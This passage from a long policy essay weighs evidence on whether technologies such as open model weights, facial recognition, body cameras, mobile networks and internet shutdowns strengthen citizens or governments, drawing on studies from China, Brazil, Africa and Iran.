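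The economist Robin Hanson questions how likely devastation is in his reply, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming more destructive, whether with guns, germs or computer hacking. He also worries that extreme cases make bad policy. It is reasonable to ask for such data before making everyone in the world wear cameras. But a black ball could be discovered suddenly, so a flat trend in past attacks would give only limited reassurance.

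### What to do about model weights

An AI developer has to decide whether to release a model's weights so that others can run it on their own computers. Supporters of the access claim generally favour release, because a model that stays on a company's servers is one that the company or the state can withdraw. People who want protection to come first would decide case by case:

| Model | Access claim | Protection first |
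|---|---|---|
| Translates and writes ordinary text | Release | Release |
| Finds flaws in software | Release | Let people who maintain software use it first, then release |
| Helps a novice to make a pandemic virus | Release, or make a narrow exception | Withhold until defences exist |

The delay in the second row would be useful because programmers can often fix a flaw within weeks. The delay in the third row might have to last many years, because people can't install filters in every building that quickly. Mistakes are also harder to correct after an open-weight model is released, because its developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Users can retrain the model to do things its developer tried to prevent, although Buterin notes that this takes some extra effort.

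A libertarian would ask who gets the model during the delay. Those with early access would probably include government agencies, which could use newly discovered flaws to break into citizens' phones before anyone fixed them. Thierer's rule allows an exception in the third row because the harm there would be so serious.

Withholding weights also gives more power to the companies that hold them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) argues that a world dominated by a few firms' models is authoritarian in structure, whatever the firms intend. Users can't transfer the months of conversations and corrections they have built up with one company's system to a competitor's. Law similarly warns that many people may use a technology that only a few govern. Open weights help counter this concentration of power because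 universities, start-ups and hobbyists can adapt an existing model for far less than it cost to train.

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin asks whether people might support banning extremely advanced AI research and requiring all other models to be open source. The open-source rule would prevent any company from monopolizing the permitted models. But unless the ban covered the software-flaw model in the table, its developers would have to release it immediately, which would give defenders no head start. Buterin also doesn't say who should decide which models are too dangerous to build.

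## Surveillance: whether citizens can watch back

Surveillance is a good test of the four positions because researchers have measured the effects of police watching citizens and of cameras recording police. The parity claim holds here only if watching officials restrains them about as much as police surveillance restrains citizens, for example by keeping people away from protests.

### Brin's two cities

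In *The Challenge of an Open Society*, the first chapter of his 1998 book *The Transparent Society*, the physicist and science fiction writer David Brin asks readers to imagine two near-future cities with cameras in every public place. Only the police can see the pictures in the first city, while anyone can see them in the second. Sauve's review, *The Transparent Society, David Brin*, points out that the second city also has cameras inside its police stations. Brin would rather live in the second city. He expects cameras to become smaller, cheaper and more numerous whatever anyone does, so he thinks a society can decide only who gets to see the pictures.

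David Brin makes an unusual version of the access claim. The economist Arnold Kling, writing for Econlib, notes that Brin challenges conventional libertarian thinking by arguing that liberty flourishes when the state is accountable, not when it is weak. In *David Brin's transparency page*, Brin asks whether what the government knows about people matters more than what it might do to them. He calls sousveillance, in which citizens watch and record those in power, "the wellspring of freedom".

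The security expert Bruce Schneier disagrees. In *The Myth of the “Transparent Society”* (2008), he argues that if two people learn each other's secrets, the balance between them survives only if they had similar power to begin with. Futurismic's *Schneier shreds the Transparent Society* quotes his example of a police officer who stops someone and demands identification. The officer can use the identification to search police databases and create a new record, but the person stopped can do nothing comparable with the officer's name.

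Brin replied that people won the freedom they already have by holding one another accountable, including those at the top. In a passage quoted in Futurismic's *Transparency bites*, he adds that privacy is too important to leave "in the hands of state elites". History partly supports him, since citizens have restrained governments far stronger than any one citizen. But they did so through courts, newspapers and elections, which cameras can't replace.

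Brin's *deep insights on info age problems* (2013) quotes Dan Geer, another security expert, summarizing a further argument by Schneier that preserving the balance of power means little if the effect of new information is non-linear. Linking databases is an example, because each new one adds more possible comparisons than the last. With *n* databases, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to compare. If a police force with 10 databases and a citizens' group with two each add one more, the police go from 45 pairs to 55 and the group goes from one to three, so the gap widens.

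Even perfect information may change little. McCluskey, in *Comments on David Brin's book The Transparent Society*, points out that politicians openly reward donors with favours such as sugar import quotas. The practice survives because each voter loses too little to vote differently.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence on governments watching citizens comes from China. For *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, and 2,997,105 government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019. They identified which contracts went to facial recognition AI companies, and which of those came from the police and other public security agencies.

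Local police bought more facial recognition AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, an administrative area below the province, rose by one standard deviation, police purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. This makes it hard to measure the AI's effect on unrest. The places with the most unrest often have the most AI, so a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition caused protests.

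Beraja and his colleagues got around this problem by using the weather, which police can't choose. They took 18 weather variables, such as rain, thunder and visibility, and used a statistical method to find the combinations that best predicted local unrest, especially on days when people were also protesting elsewhere in China. Then they asked whether this "protest weather" led to less unrest where the police already had more AI. In simplified form:

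unrest = *a* × police AI + *b* × protest weather + *c* × (police AI × protest weather) + other factors

*c* measures how police AI changes the effect of weather on unrest. The estimates are 0.92 for *b* and −0.23 for *c*. In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, a one standard deviation improvement in protest weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the police had one standard deviation more AI than average, it raised unrest by only 0.69, a reduction of a quarter. Where they had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was about half. Cameras without the AI had no detectable effect.

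Efficient local governments might buy more technology of all kinds and also have fewer protests. To check whether this explained the result, Beraja and colleagues ran a placebo test with AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals, banks and schools. That AI didn't significantly weaken the effect of protest weather. Neither differences in past unrest nor police hiring explained the result.

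The weather varied by chance, but police chose whether to buy facial recognition, and a chief who buys it may also recruit informers or detain organisers early. The study can't fully separate the effects of these measures. The estimate is also imprecise. With all the economic controls included, it is a 28 percent reduction, but given the margin of error on *c*, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 54 percent.

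*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, supports the finding with different data, linking 136,330 protests to cameras that software detected in 8.2 million street images. Cities whose police had facial recognition had fewer protests, particularly where cameras were dense. Cameras alone suppressed protests only within about 200 metres, and some of those protests may have moved a few streets away. This is only a correlation, but in both studies the ability to identify people matters far more than filming alone.

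Police departments that bought the AI also hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. Governments that need fewer officers on the street depend less on people who might refuse an order. Beraja says in *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024) that autocracies "may end up looking less violent" as they get better at preventing unrest. If he is right, counts of beatings and arrests will understate how much control these governments have.

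The purchases also helped the companies. Two years after winning its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent. Many of these were for commercial customers. Acemoglu and Johnson describe this kind of steering, in which a powerful buyer influences what an industry develops.

Beraja and his colleagues claim only that facial recognition provides part of the Chinese state's power to coerce people. They say they don't think China's political stability comes mainly from AI, or that its AI industry owes its success mainly to repression.

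A libertarian could fairly cite the study as evidence that the danger comes from the state, since similar AI had no clear effect on unrest when hospitals and banks bought it. But the study doesn't support the idea that wide access protects people, because thousands of Chinese companies made facial recognition software and citizens still had no way to use it against the police.

### Who buys surveillance AI abroad

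In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), the same economists, Beraja, Kao and colleagues, found 1,636 export deals from 2008 to 2021 between 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. China had 250 deals and the United States 215. China was more likely to export surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies, a pattern that didn't appear in its exports of other advanced technologies. American exports had almost no such bias.

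Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years of unrest, and they bought more Chinese weapons in those years. Mature democracies did not buy more surveillance AI during unrest. This fits the institutional view, because governments seem to want the same product for different reasons.

The economists found that elections tended to become less free and fair in autocracies and weak democracies that bought a lot of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, but they found no such decline in mature democracies. They don't say that the AI caused the decline, since a government that has decided to become more repressive may buy cameras and harass the opposition at the same time. They report that 1 of 21 heavy importers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of 23 others. If imports made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least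 that large in the same direction about 11 percent of the time.

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2024) call facial recognition a dual-use technology because it can also benefit consumers and companies, and they want trade rules to stop it from strengthening autocrats. But the benefits they mention are not political. Unlocking a phone with one's face is convenient and does nothing to restrain the police. Trade rules would at least restrict governments, unlike the restrictions libertarians usually complain about. Such rules would work poorly if only one country adopted them, because governments can often buy from another supplier.

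### Errors, backlash and bluff

Some researchers think these fears are exaggerated. University of Georgia's *The "Calibration Dilemma"* describes work by Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian, who argue that surveillance AI forces dictators to choose between flagging innocent people and missing real opponents. Suppose a city of 10 million people has 2,000 protest organisers, and a system flags 99 percent of them along with 1 percent of everyone else. It finds 1,980 organisers but also flags 99,980 other people, so about 98 percent of the suspects are innocent. A stricter system that flagged only half the organisers and one in 10,000 of the others would reduce the number of innocent suspects to about 1,000, but it would miss 1,000 organisers.

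Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to alternate between cracking down until people get angry and easing off until new opponents appear. They cite China's Covid Zero policy, under which the government monitored people broadly and treated huge numbers of them as risks. In November 2022 people in many Chinese cities protested against the restrictions, and the government dropped most of them within weeks. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* also uses China to argue that autocracies are "not simply collecting a dividend" from AI.

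The Covid protests are good evidence that surveillance doesn't make a government invulnerable. They are consistent with the findings on facial recognition, because a tool that reduces unrest by a quarter still leaves three quarters of it. Errors also hurt a dictator less than the argument implies, because the police don't have to arrest all 99,980 innocent suspects. A warning phone call might be enough to keep most of them at home.

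The two researchers add that much of the system's power is a bluff, and that people lose their fear once they learn how to evade it. This may be true of some systems, but someone deciding whether to go to a protest can't easily check whether the cameras work, and could lose their job if they're wrong.

### Cameras on the police

Police body cameras are the most thoroughly studied way of watching officers. They spread across the United States after a series of police shootings, many of which bystanders had filmed. In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (2019), Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock randomly assigned 1,189 officers in Washington, DC, to wear cameras and 1,035 to go without, and followed them for at least seven months.

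The cameras made no detectable difference. Officers with cameras reported 74 more uses of force per 1,000 officers a year, but the standard error was 87, so this could easily be chance. Complaints from the public, arrests for disorderly conduct and court outcomes didn't change significantly either.

Yokum and colleagues considered several explanations. Officers without cameras often worked beside officers who had them, so both groups may have behaved better. But force and complaints didn't change in either group after the cameras arrived. People with phones may already have been filming so much that another camera added nothing. If so, the cameras should have helped more at night, when fewer people are filming, but they didn't. A remaining weakness is that the figures on force came from the officers' own reports.

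The trial is only a partial test of Brin's idea. Washington's police wore the cameras and stored the footage, which is closer to his first city than his second. Officers also controlled when the cameras recorded, though they mostly followed the rules. A review of 30 studies, summarised by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, found that body cameras may not substantially change most behaviour, but that giving officers less choice about when to record may reduce their use of force.

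From June 2021, São Paulo's military police, who do most of the city's ordinary patrol work, wore cameras that recorded throughout the shift, so officers had almost no choice about when to record. Supervisors had to review the footage regularly. *Body-Worn Cameras and Racial Disparities in Police Violence* (Fagundes, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) compares areas that got the cameras early with areas that were still waiting, and estimates that the cameras reduced killings by police by 51.8 percent. The entire decline was among Black people, whom police had been killing at a much higher rate than they killed white people.

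Officers didn't seem to achieve this by avoiding work, since they recorded more incidents than before, including about twice as many reports of domestic violence. Civilians were no less likely to resist or disobey, so it was probably the police who changed their behaviour. São Paulo's police had been killing people at about six times the US rate, which left much more room for improvement than in Washington.

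The Fórum Brasileiro de Segurança Pública's *As câmeras corporais na Polícia Militar do Estado de São Paulo* (2025) reports that killings by on-duty military police in São Paulo state fell by 60.7 percent between 2020 and 2022, then rose by 153.5 percent between 2022 and 2024, returning almost to their 2020 level.

Officers still had cameras in 2024, but Tarcísio de Freitas, who had questioned their value during his campaign, had become governor in 2023. Omega Research Foundation's *Police lethality rises in São Paulo amid declining support for Body-Worn Cameras* (2025) says that his government weakened internal oversight, and that the police, who control the footage, repeatedly kept it from public defenders. The state also planned to replace the cameras with models that record only when the officer or a remote operator switches them on, according to *SL 1696* (2024), a decision of Brazil's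 Supreme Court (STF).

The pandemic probably caused some of the decline before 2022 by keeping people off the streets. Even so, the reversal is hard to explain by anything in the cameras themselves. The Council on Criminal Justice similarly concludes that cameras can reduce complaints against American police, and perhaps police use of force, where a department already has strong training, supervision and oversight.

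In December 2024 Freitas said he regretted his earlier attitude to the cameras. Brasil de Fato reports that he was under pressure over the rising number of deaths and widely shared images of crimes by police officers. Video influenced the governor, but only after police had killed 712 people in the state that year.

### When a bystander's video worked

The murder of George Floyd in Minneapolis is probably the best-known case in which a citizen's recording led to punishment. On the evening he died in May 2020, the police publicly attributed his death to a "medical incident". Darnella Frazier, a 17-year-old passer-by, had filmed the officer Derek Chauvin kneeling on Floyd's neck for about nine minutes, and posted the video online that night. A jury convicted Chauvin of murder the following April, and a judge sentenced him to 22 and a half years in prison.

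The officers at the scene wore body cameras, so the city had its own recordings when the police issued that statement. Frazier's video mattered because the police didn't control it. The case strongly supports Brin, and also the access claim as it applies to phones and the right to film.

But Chauvin's conviction depended on much more than the video. Millions of people protested, the state's attorney general took over the prosecution, and other officers testified against him. In 1991 a Los Angeles resident filmed police officers beating Rodney King. That video was also seen around the world, but a state jury convicted none of the four officers, though a federal jury later convicted two of them.

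Frazier's video did not end police killings in the United States either. According to figures cited by FWD.us, a campaign group, police killed 1,314 people in 2025, compared with 1,028 in 2014, before body cameras were common. Too much else changed over those years to say what the number would have been without cameras.

### How the state's advantage works

The police and a protester can both record each other, but they can do very different things with the recording:

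| Step | Police watching a protester | Protester watching an officer |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Street cameras, drones, phone records | A phone, unless the officer takes it |
| Identify | Match the face to an identity database | Read a badge, or ask the public for a name |
| Learn more | Order companies and other agencies to hand over data | Request records, which the police may refuse |
| Impose a cost | Detain, fine or charge the person | Persuade a prosecutor, a court or voters to act |

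The state can do most of its surveillance without anyone else's agreement, especially where courts are weak. African Arguments' *AI and the New Machinery of African Repression* describes how a government can stop a Sunday protest if it identifies the organisers on Saturday. Officials can call the organisers' employers, delay their passports or reopen their tax files without sending police to the square. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) cites mapping that showed cameras concentrated where opposition parties organise rather than where crime is highest.

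A citizen can fail at every step. Suppose bystanders film half of all unlawful beatings by police. Half of those videos identify the officer, prosecutors bring charges in one-fifth of those cases, and juries convict in half of the trials:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 2.5 percent

In this example, whose numbers are invented, the conviction rate would rise from 2.5 to 5 percent if bystanders filmed every beating instead of half. If they still filmed only half, but an independent prosecutor brought charges in four-fifths of the cases where the officer was known, it would rise to 10 percent. The prosecutor would add three times as many convictions as the extra filming, which illustrates why the spread of phones may have restrained the police less than Brin hoped.

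Cheaper AI won't necessarily help citizens catch up with governments. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) points out that widely available chatbots can already classify text, analyse social networks and write code, all building blocks of state surveillance systems. Journalists can use the same abilities to search leaked documents or sort through thousands of protest videos. But they would still lack the power to punish anyone, and the identity records and phone data that governments can often demand.

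Citizens do have one advantage, because a single video can reach the whole country and start a movement, while the police have to watch thousands of people to prevent one from forming. Such videos are rare and nobody can plan them, so they are a poor deterrent. An officer who thinks one beating in forty leads to a conviction may not worry much about cameras.

### Licence plate readers in the United States

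Elected governments also build surveillance systems that they fail to control. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems, one each from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They found many of the same problems in democracies and autocracies, though they had expected large differences. These problems included police use of data collected for other purposes, gaps in the law and safeguards that existed mainly on paper. They studied only six systems and didn't measure how much harm each one did, so their results don't show that British and Chinese surveillance are equally oppressive.

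An American example is Flock Safety, whose roadside cameras read the licence plates of passing cars. Thousands of police departments use them, and many let other departments search their data. In May 2025 a Texas sheriff's office searched more than 83,000 cameras across the country, including some in states where abortion is legal, for a woman who had ended her own pregnancy. The sheriff said her family was worried about her safety, but records released later showed that deputies had opened a death investigation and asked prosecutors whether they could charge her.

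The national system for tracking cars grew out of thousands of separate local purchases rather than a central design. Sania and colleagues argue that fragmented systems like this can escape oversight because responsibility is spread among so many organisations. Decentralisation also does not necessarily protect freedom, because one deputy may be able to search an entire network even if it has thousands of owners.

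The case also shows that citizens can watch back successfully. Flock's software logs each search and the officer's stated reason for it. Journalists found the Texas search in these logs, which were available through public records laws. Illinois bans the use of its plate data for such investigations, so officials there opened an inquiry, and Flock blocked some out-of-state departments from using Illinois cameras. Several cities later ended their contracts with Flock.

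People achieved this without filming the police, but they needed a log that officers couldn't switch off, a right to read it and a law that the search might have broken. The safeguard is still fragile, because an officer who types "investigation" as the reason for a search will probably attract no attention. Companies can also limit how governments use their products, which became an issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

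### What nobody has measured yet

Surveillance can clearly serve both oppression and freedom, as the possibility claim says. Parity is false for facial recognition in China, where the police gained a tool that reduces unrest and citizens gained nothing of similar value. Parity is probably false in most democracies too, but the size of the gap is unknown because nobody has measured the effects of watching citizens and of watching the state in the same place. The research on China counts protests and the research on São Paulo counts deaths, so the results aren't directly comparable.

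Repeating the Chinese study in democracies would test the institutional view, which predicts that protest won't fall where courts are strong. Police forces in Britain, for example, adopted live facial recognition at different times, so researchers could compare turnout at protests before and after each force began using it. If turnout fell as much as in China, there would be a strong case for banning the technology at demonstrations.

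Brin's second city also needs a trial. A police force could randomly choose half of its stations to send their body camera footage to an independent office, which would have to release it to anyone with a complaint. The other stations would keep control of their footage, as most do now. To avoid the weakness in the Washington trial, researchers would need to count injuries from hospital records rather than officers' reports. If the use of force fell only at the first group of stations, police control of the footage would be a likely reason body cameras have so often disappointed. If it didn't fall at either group, Schneier's doubts about mutual watching would apply even where citizens can see everything the police record.

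## Communication: whether open networks weaken or strengthen rulers

Radio, mobile phones and the internet spread unevenly, so researchers could measure how each affected votes, protests and trust in government. The results support Diamond's hopes for the internet in some places and Morozov's fears in others.

### Radio before and after Hitler

From 1929 the German government broadcast political news that favoured the republic. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the Nazis took over the same transmitters. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov, Petrova and colleagues, 2015) uses this change to measure the effect of radio. It estimates signal strength in each district from the transmitters' power and the terrain, then compares changes in the Nazi vote between districts with good and poor reception. Comparing radio owners with other Germans would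 have proved little, because the two groups differed in many ways.

While the Weimar Republic controlled radio news, the Nazi vote grew more slowly in districts with good reception. By the election of 5 March 1933, five weeks after Hitler took office, radio was winning him votes. It later helped the party recruit members and encouraged people to denounce Jews to the authorities. The broadcasts worked best where antisemitism had historically been strong and backfired where it had been weak.

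The Nazi vote rose from 33 percent in November 1932 to 44 percent in March 1933, but radio explains only part of the rise, since stormtroopers were also beating and arresting opponents. As Pool would have expected, government control of broadcasting made the takeover quick. But independent ownership didn't protect the opposition newspapers, which the Nazis shut down within months.

The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott found an even worse effect in Rwanda, where hills kept some villages from receiving a radio station that urged Hutus to kill Tutsis. In a 2014 paper, he attributed about a tenth of the violence in the 1994 genocide, or some 51,000 perpetrators, to the broadcasts.

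Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020) studied VK, Russia's largest social network, during the 2011 protests over a disputed election. VK had spread early in the home towns of people who happened to study alongside its founder, Pavel Durov, so its reach varied between cities partly by chance. A 10 percent increase in VK's reach raised the number of protesters by 19 percent. It apparently did so by helping people coordinate rather than by turning them against the government, because it also increased support for the government.

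Durov lost control of VK in 2014. Russian internet providers must now keep VK running when the government shuts down other services, according to *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), the latest annual report on internet freedom from the American group Freedom House.

### Mobile phones in African recessions

Two-way networks might be harder for rulers to exploit than radio. In *Liberation Technology*, Manacorda and Tesei (2020) tested this with data from Africa for 1998 to 2012. They divided the continent into squares about 55 kilometres across and compared phone coverage with the number of protests in each.

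Phone companies build masts first in busy towns, where protests are also more common. The two economists therefore used lightning much as the study of facial recognition in China used the weather. Lightning damages masts and so slows the spread of coverage. Where strikes were one standard deviation more frequent, coverage grew about 0.25 percentage points a year more slowly. Using only the differences in coverage that lightning predicts, the test looks roughly like this:

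protests = *a* × coverage + *b* × (coverage × fall in economic growth) + other factors

Phones had no detectable effect on protests in ordinary times. But when national growth fell by one standard deviation, about 4 percentage points, protests per person rose by 8 to 23 percent more in areas with full coverage than in areas with none, depending on the protest data used. If such a slowdown led to 100 protests in an area without coverage, it would lead to between 108 and 123 in a similar area with full coverage.

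In years before an area could have had mobile phones, lightning there had no relationship with protests. This suggests that lightning does not affect protests other than through phones, for example by damaging crops. People's own answers in surveys followed the same pattern, so the result is probably not just due to phones making journalists more likely to hear about a protest.

The surveys also help to explain the effect. People protest more readily when others do, and a 10-point rise in the share of fellow citizens taking part made each person about 6.5 points more likely to join. If people kept responding at this rate, a shock that brought out 1 percent of the population would bring out another 0.65 percent, who would in turn bring out 0.42 percent, and so on:

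1 ÷ (1 − 0.65) ≈ 2.9 percent

If phones raised the response from 0.65 to 0.70, the total would be 3.3 percent, so a small improvement in coordination can noticeably increase turnout. Manacorda and Tesei attribute about half of the phones' effect to coordination and the other half to better information.

The effect was strongest in undemocratic countries where the state controlled the traditional media. This is some evidence against the view that wide access helps citizens only where institutions are already good. However, the study counts protests, which a government can ignore or crush. It also mostly covers phones that could do little more than call and text.

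### What censorship changes

The next generation of networks, 3G, brought video and social media to phones. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, combined coverage maps with surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017. As 3G spread through a region, approval of the government fell, it seems mainly because people learned about real corruption. For example, after the Panama Papers leak exposed politicians' offshore companies in 2016, perceived government corruption rose more in regions with 3G.

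The effect appeared only where governments did not censor the internet. It was larger where they censored newspapers and television but left the internet open, presumably because people there had more to learn. This supports the access claim, although governments that censor differ from others in many ways, and their citizens may be afraid to tell a pollster what they think. In Europe, populist parties gained the votes that governing parties lost, while the rest of the opposition gained nothing. A less popular government is easier to remove, but its successor may not respect freedom any more than it did.

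If censorship protects rulers, helping people get around it should weaken those rulers. Chen and Yang (2019) tested this in *The Impact of Media Censorship* by offering about 1,800 students in Beijing 18 months of free access to tools that bypass China's internet filters. Nearly half never used the tools, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

The economists also gave some students small rewards for answering quizzes about stories on those sites. These students kept reading after the rewards ended, and became more critical of the government and more pessimistic about China's economy. They told their roommates little of what they had learned. Chen and Yang concluded that Chinese censorship could survive even if many people had free access.

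This is strong evidence that access alone is not enough, but the students were a privileged group in a fast-growing economy, so they resemble Africans in good years more than Africans in recessions. People also react differently when they lose something they already use. Hobbs and Roberts (2018) found that when China suddenly blocked Instagram during the 2014 protests in Hong Kong, many users got tools to evade the block and went on to read political material that the government had censored for years.

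### Killing and internet access in Syria

Keeping a network open can also help a government find its enemies. In *Repression Technology* (2020), the political scientist Anita Gohdes used software to sort records of killings by the Syrian government during the civil war into targeted killings, in which the government chose victims for who they were or what they had done, and indiscriminate ones. A larger share of the killings was targeted where people had more internet access, and the government killed more indiscriminately where it restricted access.

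Gohdes argues that security services learn whom to look for by monitoring online activity. Cutting the connection makes it harder for the opposition to organise but also leaves the government with less information. The data can't prove this explanation, because the Syrian government chose where to restrict access and may have done so where it already planned to shell whole neighbourhoods. If Gohdes is right, though, internet access can endanger the people it is supposed to protect. Encryption helps only partly, since it hides what people write but not always whom they contact.

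A ruler would ideally keep supporters and informers online and cut off everyone else. Iran's government came close to this in 2026.

### How Iran went offline

Protests began in Tehran's Grand Bazaar on 28 December 2025 after the currency collapsed, and soon spread across the country. At first the authorities slowed the internet in particular districts, so phones seemed to be connected but almost no data got through.

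The national shutdown came on Thursday 8 January. Filterwatch, a project that monitors Iranian censorship, reports that the authorities began at 15:12 by withdrawing 98.5 percent of the country's newer internet addresses, which they had difficulty monitoring with their filters. Georgia Tech's *Iran’s Latest Internet Blackout Extends to Phones and Starlink* (2026) puts the start of the main shutdown at 20:00, and by 22:15 traffic had fallen to zero. The authorities also cut mobile phones, text messages, many landlines and the National Information Network, a domestic system built to keep Iranian websites and apps running without the outside internet.

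Security forces did most of the killing at almost exactly this time. The group Iran Human Rights has identified more than 4,200 dead, and 91 percent of those with a known date of death died on 8 or 9 January, according to Gooya News' *سازمان حقوق بشر ایران فهرست بیش از ۴۲۰۰ کشتهٔ اعتراضات دی‌ماه* (2026).

Estimates of the death toll from the Iran protests range from 3,100 to over 30,000 (Salari, *Iran protests death toll could surpass 30,000, reports claim*, 2026). The government says that 3,117 people died, including members of the security forces. The US-based group HRANA counted 7,002 dead, 214 of them security personnel, and was still reviewing another 11,730 cases (Spreading Justice, *US-based rights group says Iran death toll tops 7,000*). A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that killings "occurred on a massive scale in all provinces" (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission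 on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026).

The shutdown is one reason the range is so wide. HRANA's count rose from 2,615 on 15 January to 3,919 four days later, partly because people used brief connections to send out information they had been holding, according to The National's *Rights group documents surge in Iran protest death toll* (2026). Center for Human Rights in Iran's *Unreported Atrocities* (2026) notes that the early reports also came largely from big cities, where some people had satellite internet. Deaths in small towns were probably easier to hide.

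It is harder to say whether the shutdown helped end the protests. Ray Takeyh, an Iran specialist quoted in CFR's *Iran’s Protests and the Internet Blackout That Followed*, thought its purpose was to isolate the marches so that they would die out. Yet reports of gatherings increased from 9 January. Something similar may have happened in Egypt in 2011, where the political scientist Navid Hassanpour found that protests spread to more parts of Cairo after the government cut the internet. Bangladesh's government fell in the 2024 uprising despite shutting down the internet. Iran's protests had largely stopped by mid-January, but the killing of thousands of people is enough to explain that.

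### Who stayed online, and what got out

Some Iranians stayed online throughout the shutdown. *Internet Shutdown For The Many, Access For The Few* (2026), by the digital rights group ASL19, tracked 97 verified X accounts based in Iran. Between 8 and 18 January, 64 of them published 1,368 posts, many describing the protesters as terrorists or foreign agents. ASL19 took the accounts from a website that lists people who stay online during shutdowns, so the figures don't show what share of government supporters had access. But they do show that the cut was selective. The government's spokesperson, Fatemeh Mohajerani, admitted this in March when she said access was going to those "who can better deliver the message".

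Many of these users had "white SIM cards", which bypass the national filters. Officials restored text messages first, then domestic apps, and then Google Search on 18 January, while most of the outside internet stayed blocked. Iran was moving from an ordinary filter, which blocks a list of forbidden sites, to a whitelist, which blocks everything except approved sites and users.

Starlink, the satellite internet service owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, was the main way around the state's network. Using it is illegal in Iran and carries a sentence of up to two years. According to *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* (Prakash, 2026), the authorities reportedly jammed its signals with military-grade mobile equipment and searched homes in Tehran for the dishes. Terminals also emit radio signals that drones or planes can detect. Vesteinsson reports that at least one man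 accused of having a terminal died after a violent arrest.

Starlink worked well enough for videos and testimony to reach the outside world. Filterwatch estimates that terminals inside Iran, often shared between neighbours, connected thousands of people in a country of about 92 million. Once the domestic network was working again, hundreds of thousands used a decentralised messaging app that ran on it, though it mainly connected them to people inside the country. A few proxies, which relay traffic through other computers, also worked, and people posted the settings in comments under articles on state-approved news sites.

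### The cost of cutting everyone off

Iran has become much more selective in how it shuts down the internet:

| Shutdown | Length | What the authorities left on |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | About a week | The domestic network and a little foreign access |
| Autumn 2022 | About two weeks, at night | Fixed-line internet |
| June 2025 | Two to three days | The domestic network and approved users |
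| January 2026 | 20 days | At first, almost nothing except approved users |
| February to May 2026 | 88 days | The domestic network, approved users and some paying professionals |

The latest shutdown began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader. The monitoring group NetBlocks calls it the longest nationwide shutdown in modern history, according to the Miami Herald's *Iran's Internet restored for some after 88 days of blackout*. ASL19 found that far more approved accounts were posting than in January, including those of members of parliament and military news channels. Some of these accounts falsely claimed that Iran had shot down American F-35 fighters.

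A member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce put the direct cost of the internet shutdown at $30 million to $40 million a day, with indirect losses of perhaps twice that, according to OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026). About 10 million people have jobs that depend on the internet. Independent Persian reported that NetBlocks estimated the direct loss over the 88 days at $3.287 billion, which is about $37 million a day.

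A government can afford a longer shutdown if it restores access only to selected users. If approved banks, exporters and newsrooms accounted for 60 percent of that daily loss, reconnecting only them would reduce it to about $15 million while keeping protesters offline. By May, phone companies were selling a service called Internet Pro, which cost five times as much as an ordinary connection and required customers to accept surveillance. Selective access weakens the "dictator's dilemma", the choice between a healthy economy and political control, much as Morozov predicted.

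### Iran since the reconnection

The government began to restore access on 26 May, after a committee set up by President Masoud Pezeshkian voted nine to two in favor. A court suspended the committee the same day, but the reconnection went ahead. The president's office then published a poll in which only 8.2 percent of respondents wanted to keep the restrictions as they were.

Iran's internet traffic only partly recovered in the first days back online. Cloudflare (2026), a company that carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found that Iran's traffic peaked at 40 percent of the year's earlier maximum on 26 May. Two days later it was at about 60 percent of its level before the January shutdown, according to Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026). Many more devices were online, but each could exchange very little data. Filterwatch believes the authorities did this so that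 outside monitors would register a recovery. Repairs and congestion could explain some of the low traffic, and the head of the state infrastructure company asked people to be patient.

But access was still poor months later. In August people in several cities said they couldn't open even Google, according to Gooya News' *اختلال گسترده اینترنت؛ «باز چه خوابی برای ما دیده‌اند؟»* (2026). One of them complained that only Internet Pro customers could connect, at ten times the price. In September lawmakers received a bill to tighten censorship further, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Moves To Tighten Grip On The Internet With New Bill*. Novak (2026), in *Iran’s Internet*, published by an opposition website on 1 December, describes rising prices, worsening service and a lucrative black market in VPNs, which route traffic around the filters.

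### What language models add to censorship and propaganda

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, let governments censor and persuade with far fewer staff. A filter for banned words misses jokes and deliberate misspellings, but a language model can often interpret them. In 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples, apparently meant to help a language model flag sensitive posts for censorship. The examples included complaints about rural poverty and corrupt police officers. The leak does not show how well the system worked.

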